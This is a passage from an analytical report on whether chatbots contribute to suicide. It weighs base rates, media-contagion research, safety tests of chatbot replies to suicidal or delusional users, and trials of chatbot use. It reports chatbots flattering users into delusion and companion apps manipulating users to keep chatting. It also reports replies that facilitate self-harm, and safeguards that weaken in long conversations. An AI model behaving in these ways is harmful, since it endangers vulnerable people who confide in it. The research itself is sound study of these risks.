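Newer figures raise the estimate somewhat. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional total of 48,789 suicides in 2025, or about 14.3 per 100,000 people. ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide rose from 700 million in August 2025 to 800 million by October, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If the American share stayed the same, about 77 million of those users were in the United States. The expected number of suicides among them is then about 11,000 a year, or a little over 210 a week.

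Both versions assume that users die by suicide at the same rate as the whole population. That rate includes small children, who almost never die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, so it is probably a little low for users. It would also be too low if distressed people are more likely to use chatbots, and too high if users are healthier or better off than average. Both versions also count each active account as one person.

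The first eight California lawsuits include five deaths, all in or after April 2025. On the lower estimate, about 5,500 users would have died by suicide between April and October of that year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Five deaths among users are therefore no evidence that the product raises the risk. It is also unremarkable in itself that someone used ChatGPT in the last week of their life, since all of the 180 did so by definition.

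However, the families also rely on what ChatGPT allegedly wrote to their relatives, such as the reply urging Adam Raine not to leave a sign that might have led someone to stop him. The base rate cannot explain a message like that. But it does mean that some people who would have died anyway will have had disturbing conversations with a chatbot first, so a family still has to show that the messages made a difference.

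### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people a week, including about 100,000 in the United States if Americans are typical of users. The company also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% may be unusually attached to ChatGPT.

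These figures measure distress that users express. They don't distinguish between someone who was suicidal before opening ChatGPT, someone whom it made suicidal, and someone suicidal whom it persuaded to call a friend. OpenAI did not compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, reports that an estimated 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over attempted suicide in 2024, about 1% of that age group. Yearly attempts aren't directly comparable to weekly conversations, but in a country with that much distress, a product with tens of millions of users would receive many such messages even if it were harmless.

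The estimate is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that it may change significantly, and that finding most of the worrying conversations means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 1,000 in a million users are suicidal and the system detects 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.06% of the others, that adds about 600 people. The published figure would be 0.15%, but two in five of the people counted would not be suicidal.

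OpenAI's test results can't show how many of the 1.2 million people receive harmful replies. In one set of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated checks found that the updated GPT-5 model met the company's standards 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. Applying the 9% failure rate to the 1.2 million would give about 100,000 people a week, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce failures, and says the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A reply can also fall short of the company's standards without making anyone more likely to die.

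### How a real effect could stay hidden

Suppose that each week ChatGPT's replies led to the death of one in 10,000 of those 100,000 Americans, and that the people who died would otherwise have lived. That would be 10 deaths a week, or about 520 a year, and would raise expected deaths among users from about 9,500 to about 10,000.

Nobody could detect that increase from the totals now available. The expected number is too uncertain, since using 14.3 instead of 14 per 100,000 changes it by about 200, and no one has published a count of how many users died. A handful of deaths is therefore not enough to conclude that the product is dangerous, but the base-rate argument gives no reason to think it is safe.

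The relative risk in this example is about 1.05, so if we knew nothing else about a user who died by suicide, the chance that ChatGPT caused the death would be about 5%.

### What national trends can settle

American suicides peaked at 49,476 in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, according to KFF's *Suicide Deaths*. They fell from 49,316 in 2023 to 48,824 in 2024, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%*, and the provisional total for 2025 is almost the same. Among people aged 10 to 24, the rate fell by 10.2% between 2021 and 2023, according to *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*. But the rate for Black Americans in this age group rose by 29.4% between 2018 and 2023.

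Hospital records are more recent. Singichetti and colleagues counted emergency department visits for suspected suicide attempts. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the rate fell from 99.6 per 10,000 visits of all kinds in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. That last increase, of nearly 8%, arose mostly because teenagers made fewer visits for other reasons. The number of visits for suspected attempts rose by only about 2%, so the higher rate could be mistaken for an early sign of harm from chatbots.

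These trends are evidence against a very large effect. If ChatGPT doubled the risk for its 67.7 million American users, it would add about 9,500 deaths a year and raise the national total by almost a fifth. Something else would have had to prevent nearly as many deaths for the total to stay flat.

A smaller effect could easily be present. The 520 deaths in the example are about 1% of the national total, roughly the size of the fall between 2023 and 2024. Newsday reported that experts could not say exactly why that fall happened. Suicides might have fallen further without chatbots, or chatbots might have contributed to the fall. In Canada, the suicide rate dropped by about 4.8% a year from 2018 to 2024, according to *Trends in Canadian Suicide Mortality by Age and Sex*. Crediting chatbots with that decline would be a mistake, because it began four years before ChatGPT existed.

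### Suicides after celebrity deaths

Sudden effects are much easier to detect in population data than gradual ones. An extra 520 suicides spread over a year would not be noticeable in the national total, but the same number in a single month would raise that month's total by about 13%.

That is about the size of the increase that researchers have found after heavy press coverage of a suicide. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* cites a pooled analysis of 31 studies that found a 13% increase. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 8% to 18% in the month or two after a celebrity's suicide. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after Goethe's 1774 novel about a young man who kills himself. People said at the time that the book had led readers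 to kill themselves, and some countries banned it.

Using daily records from South Korea from 2005 to 2018, Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, found that suicides rose by an average of 16.4% within a day of reports that a celebrity had died by suicide. The rise was larger among people of the same sex as the celebrity. A general rise in unhappiness would not explain the timing or the difference by sex, so the reports are by far the most likely cause.

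The average effect may still be smaller than the best-known studies suggest. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides* warns that researchers tend to choose deaths that seemed to have a large impact. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* cites a study of 109 celebrity suicides in Japan, too many to be just a few famous cases, which found that suicides rose by only 4.7%.

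This research suggests that news reports contribute to some deaths, even though they cannot reply to their readers. A song or a story could plausibly contribute to a death too, although the families who sued over them in the older cases lost.

### The dispute over *13 Reasons Why*

The evidence on fiction is weaker, and much of it concerns one television series. Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl's suicide, at the end of March 2017. A team led by Jeffrey Bridge compared monthly suicides in the United States before and after the release. According to Healio (2019), the team found a 28.9% increase among 10- to 17-year-olds in April, with a plausible range of 9% to 53%. The team also estimated 195 additional deaths in that age group by the end of the year, and found no significant rise among adults aged 18 to 64.

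Bridge's team had expected girls to be affected most, but the increase appeared only among boys. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, thought this suspicious. Suicides among young men had already been rising for years, and rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. Romer removed the long-term trend from the same data and again found an increase among boys in April. But the increase in March, before almost anyone could have seen the series, was equally large, and there was no significant increase over April to June as a whole.

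Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied in *Romer study fails at following core principles of reanalysis* that their methods had allowed for trends and seasons, and that Romer had confirmed their main result. They attributed the March increase to trailers Netflix had shown that month, and pointed out that a boy in the series also attempts suicide. They added that a second team had found an increase in both sexes among people up to age 19.

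In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020), Romer answered that trailers were unlikely to have as much effect as the series itself. Other researchers had found that Google searches about suicide did not rise noticeably until April. Romer also argued that Bridge's forecasting method assumed a straight-line trend and so underestimated how fast suicides among boys were already rising.

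Romer's argument about timing is stronger. The trailers could explain the March increase, but there is no evidence that they did. The second team also studied American suicides in the same months, so many of the same deaths appear in both studies, and its result adds less support than it seems to. But Romer did not show that the series was harmless. The data for girls show a small, statistically insignificant increase in April and none in March, which is what a modest effect might look like. Romer suggests that the series may have helped some viewers and harmed others, which would make either effect hard to see in total counts.

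Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues later pooled the second American study with a Canadian one and found an 18% increase in suicides among young people. They also found signs that studies with negative results had gone unpublished. Two of the researchers had led the pooled studies. An effect is plausible, but the figure of 195 deaths is too uncertain to treat as the number the series caused.

Romer thought weekly figures might have settled the question by showing whether the March increase had ended before the release. ChatGPT is harder to study this way because people adopted it over several years. And if suicides rose in the weeks after newspapers reported a teenager's death and the lawsuit that followed, the reporting might be the cause, whatever the chatbot had done.

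## How a chatbot differs from a song or a game as a possible cause

To understand what a chatbot does to one person, we need to look beyond death totals at what it can do that a song or a game cannot, and at what it writes to people in distress. Researchers have tested chatbots' replies extensively since 2025.

### Seven features compared

| | Song | Game | Social feed | Search engine | Human confidant | Chatbot |
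|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the individual | No | To moves, rarely to words | No, though other users may | With links | Yes | Yes |
| Knows of the person's distress | No | No | Can only guess from behaviour | If the person types it | If told, or by noticing | If told |
| Remembers | No | Saved progress | Viewing history | Often | Yes | Within a chat, and often between chats |
| Adapts | No | Difficulty and plot | Choice of posts | Choice of results | Yes | Content and tone |
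| Persists in private | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when awake and willing | Yes |
| Gives specific help | No | No | Rarely | General pages | Yes | Yes |
| Could call for help | No | No | Only if the company arranges it | Shows a helpline | Yes | Only if the company arranges it |

Nearly every feature in the table existed before chatbots, but no earlier product combined so many of them. The closest match to a chatbot is a human confidant, as Michelle Carter was to Conrad Roy. The main differences are that a chatbot is available at any hour and usually cannot bring in another person to help.

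Each difference between a chatbot and a song or game could raise or lower the risk. A chatbot's reply can approve of a user's plan or cast doubt on it. People may also tell a chatbot things they would hide from a parent. That gives the chatbot a chance to help that no record company ever had. But it also means that a careless answer reaches someone very vulnerable, and nobody else may find out.

Memory lets a chatbot connect a cheerful message tonight with the despair a user expressed last week, but it also lets the user resume a dark conversation where it stopped. Adapting to a user can pull a chatbot towards the user's false beliefs, but it can also help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that when researchers made a chatbot adapt its replies to signs of delusion in the user's language, such language increased much less over the conversation.

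A chatbot may keep a suicidal person company at three in the morning until the danger passes, or the person may talk to it instead of waking a family member. The specific help it gives can be a plan for getting through the night or, as Adam Raine's parents allege, an assessment of preparations for suicide.

A friend who becomes frightened for a teenager can phone a parent. Companies can give a chatbot a similar ability, and OpenAI has announced alerts for parents, but *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that the alerts did not work as intended. A teenager who expects an alert may also stop confiding in anybody.

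### Agreement that builds over many messages

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that the same van has parked outside his house twice. If the chatbot praises him for noticing, he may start looking for vans and report each one. The model then bases its replies on a conversation that includes its earlier praise. The title of *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) names this process, in which a sycophantic chatbot reinforces a belief that nobody else gets to question. But agreement is not always harmful. A girl who thinks her classmates are bullying her may be right, and a chatbot that believes her may help her report it.

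Real chat logs are the best evidence of what such conversations contain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose relatives said so. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. An AI model sorted the messages into categories and agreed with human readers about 78% of the time.

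More than 70% of the chatbots' messages counted as sycophantic, and 37.5% attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. The first figure is weaker evidence against the chatbots than it seems, because it includes summaries of what the user had just written. These made up 36% of the chatbots' messages, and a good counsellor would offer them too. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots flatter contented users just as often. If they do, flattery alone does not explain why these 19 users came to harm.

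*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested how soon models treat a user's messages as signs of illness. In late 2025, the researchers sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user whose odd experiences develop into delusion. Four psychology students rated the replies. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never treated the messages as signs of illness. GPT-5.1 Instant first did so on day 7 but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 first treated them as signs of illness and suggested a break on day 3, which the researchers considered premature.

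Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have gone differently. The user's messages followed a fixed script, so the user's delusion grew whatever the model wrote. The test can therefore show which models went along with a delusion, but not whether going along with it made the delusion worse.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long exchanges, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". According to Public Citizen, the company gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a helpline at first but many messages later gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented.

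In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer conversation history changes a model's replies. They used 589 excerpts of real conversations from 18 users who had experienced delusions. They gave a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

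This is good evidence that conversation length matters, because only the history changed while the user's latest message stayed the same. But another chatbot had written the replies in that history, and they often endorsed the delusion. With a newer model, the conversation might never have gone that far.

Long use would be riskier even if safeguards never weakened. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is dangerous and the failures are independent. A user who receives 300 replies then has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of getting at least one dangerous reply. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer users would receive a dangerous reply, but those who did would receive several.

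### Displacement and the pressure to keep talking

Public Citizen argues that loneliness, like hunger, prompts people to seek what they lack. A chatbot that eases loneliness may remove the reason to phone a friend, leaving the user more isolated but less aware of it. Cha and colleagues give the example of a teenager who wants to fit in at school but whose chatbot encourages them to withdraw from classmates. A filter that checks only for forbidden content would not catch such a reply.

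A chatbot could also bring people together, for instance by helping a boy work out what to tell his father. The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to help connect people to human support. A chatbot that flatly refuses to discuss a problem can also fail to do this, because a young person who already finds it hard to ask for help may give up.

Some companion apps push users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps by having GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each app's answer was manipulative. Answers they judged manipulative included telling users they were leaving too soon, hinting at a secret and describing the character grabbing the user's arm.

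The rate of manipulative answers was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so companion apps do not have to manipulate users.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied its answer. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity, but not enjoyment, partly explained the difference. Many people who kept writing politely repeated that they had to go.

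Random assignment makes this convincing evidence that a chatbot's wording can change what people do. But the change was small, and the participants were paid volunteers who had just started using the chatbot. A user with a long attachment might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore such pleas. Another experiment found that the tactics made people more inclined to quit the app, so a company that uses them may eventually lose customers.

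Moore, Anthis and colleagues also found in the logs that the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Affection may have kept people talking, or people who planned to talk for longer may have been more likely to express it.

### What chatbots write to suicidal users

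Early tests used single questions, so they did not test what happens when a person keeps talking. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the most dangerous group, but they often answered those in the next most dangerous group.

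Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots in September 2026, including recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

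Every chatbot recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of cases it did so in its first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals from the user, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which critics fear will displace outside help. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that recommended it.

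Persistence may not be a good measure of safety, however. Gemini 3.7 Flash asked whether the user was safe in only 2% of its replies to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 asked in all of them, and raised outside help again in 76% of conversations after the change of subject. Repeated mentions of a helpline might help a suicidal person, or might lead them to close the app. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested which approach leads more people to get help.

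*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports more failures to refer than Nepal and colleagues found. Chatbots spotted distress well but frequently did not direct users to resources. One possible reason for the difference is that every user in the test by Nepal and colleagues mentioned suicidal thoughts outright, which makes the need for a referral obvious.

Indirect requests are harder for chatbots to handle safely. The research group Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with dozens of chatbots, using anonymised patterns of real messages from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to InternetUA's *Провал захисту ШІ* (2026), the chatbots almost never urged users to harm themselves, but most would carry out some indirect requests, such as writing a goodbye letter. Some gave a helpline number and did the dangerous task in the same reply. Counting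 referrals, as OpenAI did in the Raine case, would miss this failure.

Companion apps did much worse than the leading assistants in a test by a Singapore government agency. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations on public products between May and July 2026 for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. An AI model played six people, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model, GPT-5.4, counted harmful behaviours in the chatbots' replies, such as minimising distress, discouraging human contact or helping with a plan.

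| Product | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Chatbots that recognised a crisis did not always reply safely. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of its conversations and behaved harmfully in about the same share. The companion apps could sound sympathetic but rarely referred the user to crisis help.

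The gap between products is so large that it is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Six experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour, but not GPT-5.4's judgements of the conversations. GPT-5.4 may also be lenient towards GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model.

Real users have received dangerous replies too. The 19 people in the log study wrote 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven. These figures cannot be used to estimate a rate for ordinary users, because the researchers looked for people who had come to harm.

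### Whether newer models behave better

OpenAI's models have improved on delusions, though not steadily. When Moore, Mock and colleagues had different models continue the same conversations, 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or implying that the chatbot was conscious. The figure rose to 50.3% for GPT-4o, the model in the first eight California lawsuits, and fell to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also discouraged self-harm and violence far more often than the chatbots in the original logs had.

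The original replies scored 86.2% for delusional behaviour, but they are a poor baseline because the researchers picked those stretches of conversation for their bad replies. Almost any second attempt would look better, and GPT-4o's new replies did improve on its originals. It is fairer to compare GPT-4o's new replies with GPT-5.4's.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an AI model played the user and research assistants graded the replies. In the ordinary ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, though GPT-5 still flattered users and rarely challenged them.

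They also ran the test through the API, which programmers use to reach a model without the app. GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. Nepal and colleagues tested chatbots only through an API, so people using the apps may get different replies. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test through the API two months later, the model's behaviour had reversed. Establishing what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine in 2025 therefore requires his own logs rather than a test of today's version.

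Recent results on suicide are mixed. Transluce found that direct safeguards had improved, but Nepal and colleagues found that the newer version stopped making referrals sooner in all five pairs. In OpenAI's two pairs, persistence in making referrals fell by about half. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the product failed Common Sense Media's tests in five key areas in October 2026. That result reflects the campaign group's demanding standard as well as what the chatbot wrote.

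The leading general assistants now encourage delusions and self-harm much less than GPT-4o did. They still handle indirect requests and long conversations poorly, and the companion apps tested in 2026 were much less safe.

### People once said the same about games

Sceptics can reply that Justice Breyer and others once had plausible reasons to expect interactivity to make games especially dangerous too. In 2005, a table like the one above would have ranked games as riskier than songs because games respond and adapt to the player. Later research found at most a very small effect on aggression. A new mechanism is therefore a reason to look for an effect, but not evidence of one.

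This reply is strong, but games and chatbots are interactive in different ways. A game responds to what a player does in an imaginary world, whereas a chatbot can respond to what users write about their own lives. One person's words can influence another's decision about suicide, as they did in the Carter case, but we don't know how often a chatbot's words have as much influence. Some users treat a chatbot as a close friend, while others would not take its advice on whether to live or die.

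The goodbye experiment comes closest to filling this gap because it measured what people did. But staying in a chat for another minute is very different from self-harm. Violent games did contain violence, and the dispute was about its effect on players. Similarly, a chatbot's dangerous reply may be easy to document while its effect remains unknown.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists traits that might do damage, such as jealousy of the user's friends or a relationship with no natural end, and describes the links from each trait to harm as hypotheses for others to test. Under its definition, an AI companion harms people only if they end up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one.

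None of these tests of suicidal conversations measured whether people who received dangerous replies were injured more often than similar people who did not. In most of them, a script or another program supplied the messages instead of a human user. The results from Singapore show that Character.AI's characters often wrote dangerous things to someone who seemed suicidal, but finding out whether such replies were followed by more injuries would require a study of real people.

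## What studies of chatbot users have found

Researchers have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot, followed users over time, run one-time surveys, and collected accounts from patients and teenagers. Random assignment gives the strongest evidence about cause, because chance rather than loneliness decides who uses the chatbot. But the trials so far have lasted only weeks, studied adults, and measured feelings rather than injuries.

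### Trials that assigned people to a chatbot

Four trials are the most useful for judging everyday use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested the companion app Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. University of British Columbia researchers built an AI "friend" called Sam for the trial described in the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot warmer or colder and compared the effects in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

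| Trial | People and length | What the researchers varied | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 28 days | Text or voice; personal, impersonal or free topics | Differences in loneliness of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4 | No group without a chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 21 days | Replika or word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health | Too small to detect a modest effect |
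| UBC | 296 first-year students, 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or one-sentence diary | Chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the diary | Students have many other chances to meet people |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot; emotional or political topics | Warmth had no effect on emotional health; emotional topics left people 0.06 of a standard deviation worse off than political ones | No randomly chosen group without a chatbot |

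In the ChatGPT trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. This doesn't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to it. They asked everyone to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and participants decided whether to continue beyond that. A man whose girlfriend left him in the second week, for example, might chat for longer and also grow lonelier, and adjusting for his loneliness on the first day would not account for the breakup.

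Fang and colleagues did assign the topics and whether people used text or voice, but these made very little difference. Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the researchers compared people with the same daily minutes of use, and the type of chatbot affected those minutes. Text users averaged about 4.4 minutes a day, and users of the more expressive voice about 6.2. Someone who typed for six minutes was therefore keener than most text users, while someone who talked for six minutes was typical, so the two may have differed in more than their chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, was responsible.

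The Replika trial had a proper comparison group, but only 155 people finished it. With about 78 people in each group, it was likely to detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is five times the benefit that Allcott and colleagues found when people left Facebook for a month. The trial found no effect, but that is weak evidence that there was none. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it helped their relationships more, but they scored no better on a separate measure of social health. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on users' own opinions of what a chatbot did for them.

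Students at UBC felt less negative after chatting with a chatbot called Sam than after writing in a diary, but two weeks later they were no less lonely. Those who had texted another student were about 9% less lonely, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), notes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have retained earlier chats. If the result holds, a chatbot can leave someone lonelier than they would have been by replacing a conversation with a person, without otherwise harming them. The result would not apply to someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody.

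Kirk and colleagues ran the most precise of the four trials. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship, and people talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. After a month, the difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 of a standard deviation either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect over that period. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than people who discussed politics, but about as well off as a separate group that had used the chatbot only once. The emotional conversations may therefore have been unhelpful rather than harmful, though people were not randomly assigned to the separate group.

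Warmth did affect attachment. On a 100-point scale, people with a warm chatbot were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Their enjoyment declined over the same weeks. Among all participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency. Some people would show that pattern by chance because individual ratings go up and down, so the comparison between groups is more reliable. In that comparison, the warm version produced one extra case for every 23 users.

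None of these trials resembles the use alleged in the lawsuits, such as Adam Raine's more than 300 chats a day. Very heavy emotional use is also rare. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to classify more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The study cannot show why, and people chose whether to answer the survey, but it suggests that a trial of typical users would include few of these heavy users.

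Trials this size would probably also miss rare but severe harms. If a month of use caused a suicidal crisis in one person in 10,000, a trial of 2,028 people would have an 82% chance of including no such case.

People in a trial also use a chatbot because somebody asked them to, and they may react differently from people who seek one out. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found an advantage for AI support only when people had chosen it. If choice matters that much, a trial could underestimate the benefit to willing users. It might also underestimate the harm, since people who choose a companion may grow more attached to it.

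### Following users over time

Studies that follow existing users can cover longer periods and more natural use. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The intensity of people's chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict their well-being in the second. The estimate was −0.03, where 1 would be a perfect relationship, and was not distinguishable from zero.

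The researchers did find an indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who were heavy users at the second survey had lower well-being at that time. This indirect association was also tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03. Heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which seemed to explain most of the link between their use and lower well-being. That fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being together, so the low well-being may have come first.

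About 63% of the original group did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The most intensive chatbot users were the least likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot show what happened to the people who did not return.

The largest study to address the same question in teenagers is a little older and covers AI in general rather than companions. For *AI Technology Panic*, Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice, six months apart. Those with more anxiety and depression at the first survey were more likely to depend on AI at the second, but dependence on AI did not predict later anxiety or depression. Nagata and colleagues found the reverse with social media, where heavier use came first. Huang's result supports the view that troubled teenagers turn to AI, at least over six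 months. But the teenagers reported their own use and symptoms, and AI products in China at the time were mostly much less like companions than Character.AI.

### Lonely people and the chatbots they choose

One-time surveys have produced much larger numbers than the trials. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same Stanford-led group, covered 1,131 adult Character.AI users. Those who used chatbots mainly for companionship had markedly lower well-being than other users, with a coefficient of −0.48. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more. But people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship in the first place, much as troubled teenagers may have been more likely to choose heavy metal.

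In the same survey, only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", so the number of companionship users depends on the definition. Once the researchers took companionship into account, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being. The same data could therefore support opposite headlines, one about heavy use and one about companionship.

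Self-selection also complicates surveys of young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that almost a fifth of a national sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for mental health advice. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), which gives the results in more detail, reports that the odds were 1.89 times as high among those who had spoken to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months. Many of these chatbot users had evidently recognised a problem already. Neuroscience News' *One in Three Young Adults Turn to AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2026) describes a survey of 1,500 Americans in which 34% had used chatbots this way, and these users reported more anxiety and depression.

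In an experiment reported in *I am here for you* (2025), 284 pairs of parents and young adolescents read two versions of a chatbot's replies to a teenager. One was warm and spoke of friendship, and the other made clear that it came from a machine. Adolescents who preferred the warm version had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety. The chatbot could not have caused these problems, because the adolescents only read a transcript. The study measured their preferences and did not track whether they went on to use AI companions, but it gives reason to expect that companions will attract unhappy teenagers.

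Use of AI in general shows a similar association among adults. Perlis and colleagues (2026, summarised by Harvard Kennedy School) surveyed nearly 21,000 Americans and found that daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey cannot show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

Studies in Japan and China have found the opposite association. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher well-being than people who did not, especially among the lonely. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of older people in Guangzhou, companion users were less lonely than non-users, though those who depended on the chatbot emotionally were lonelier than other users. Neither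 these results nor the American ones prove that chatbots caused the differences. Older people who use chatbots may be less lonely because they are healthier or have relatives who set the chatbot up for them. The findings may differ between studies because the effects vary by age group and country, or because different kinds of people use chatbots in each place.

### Patients with delusions

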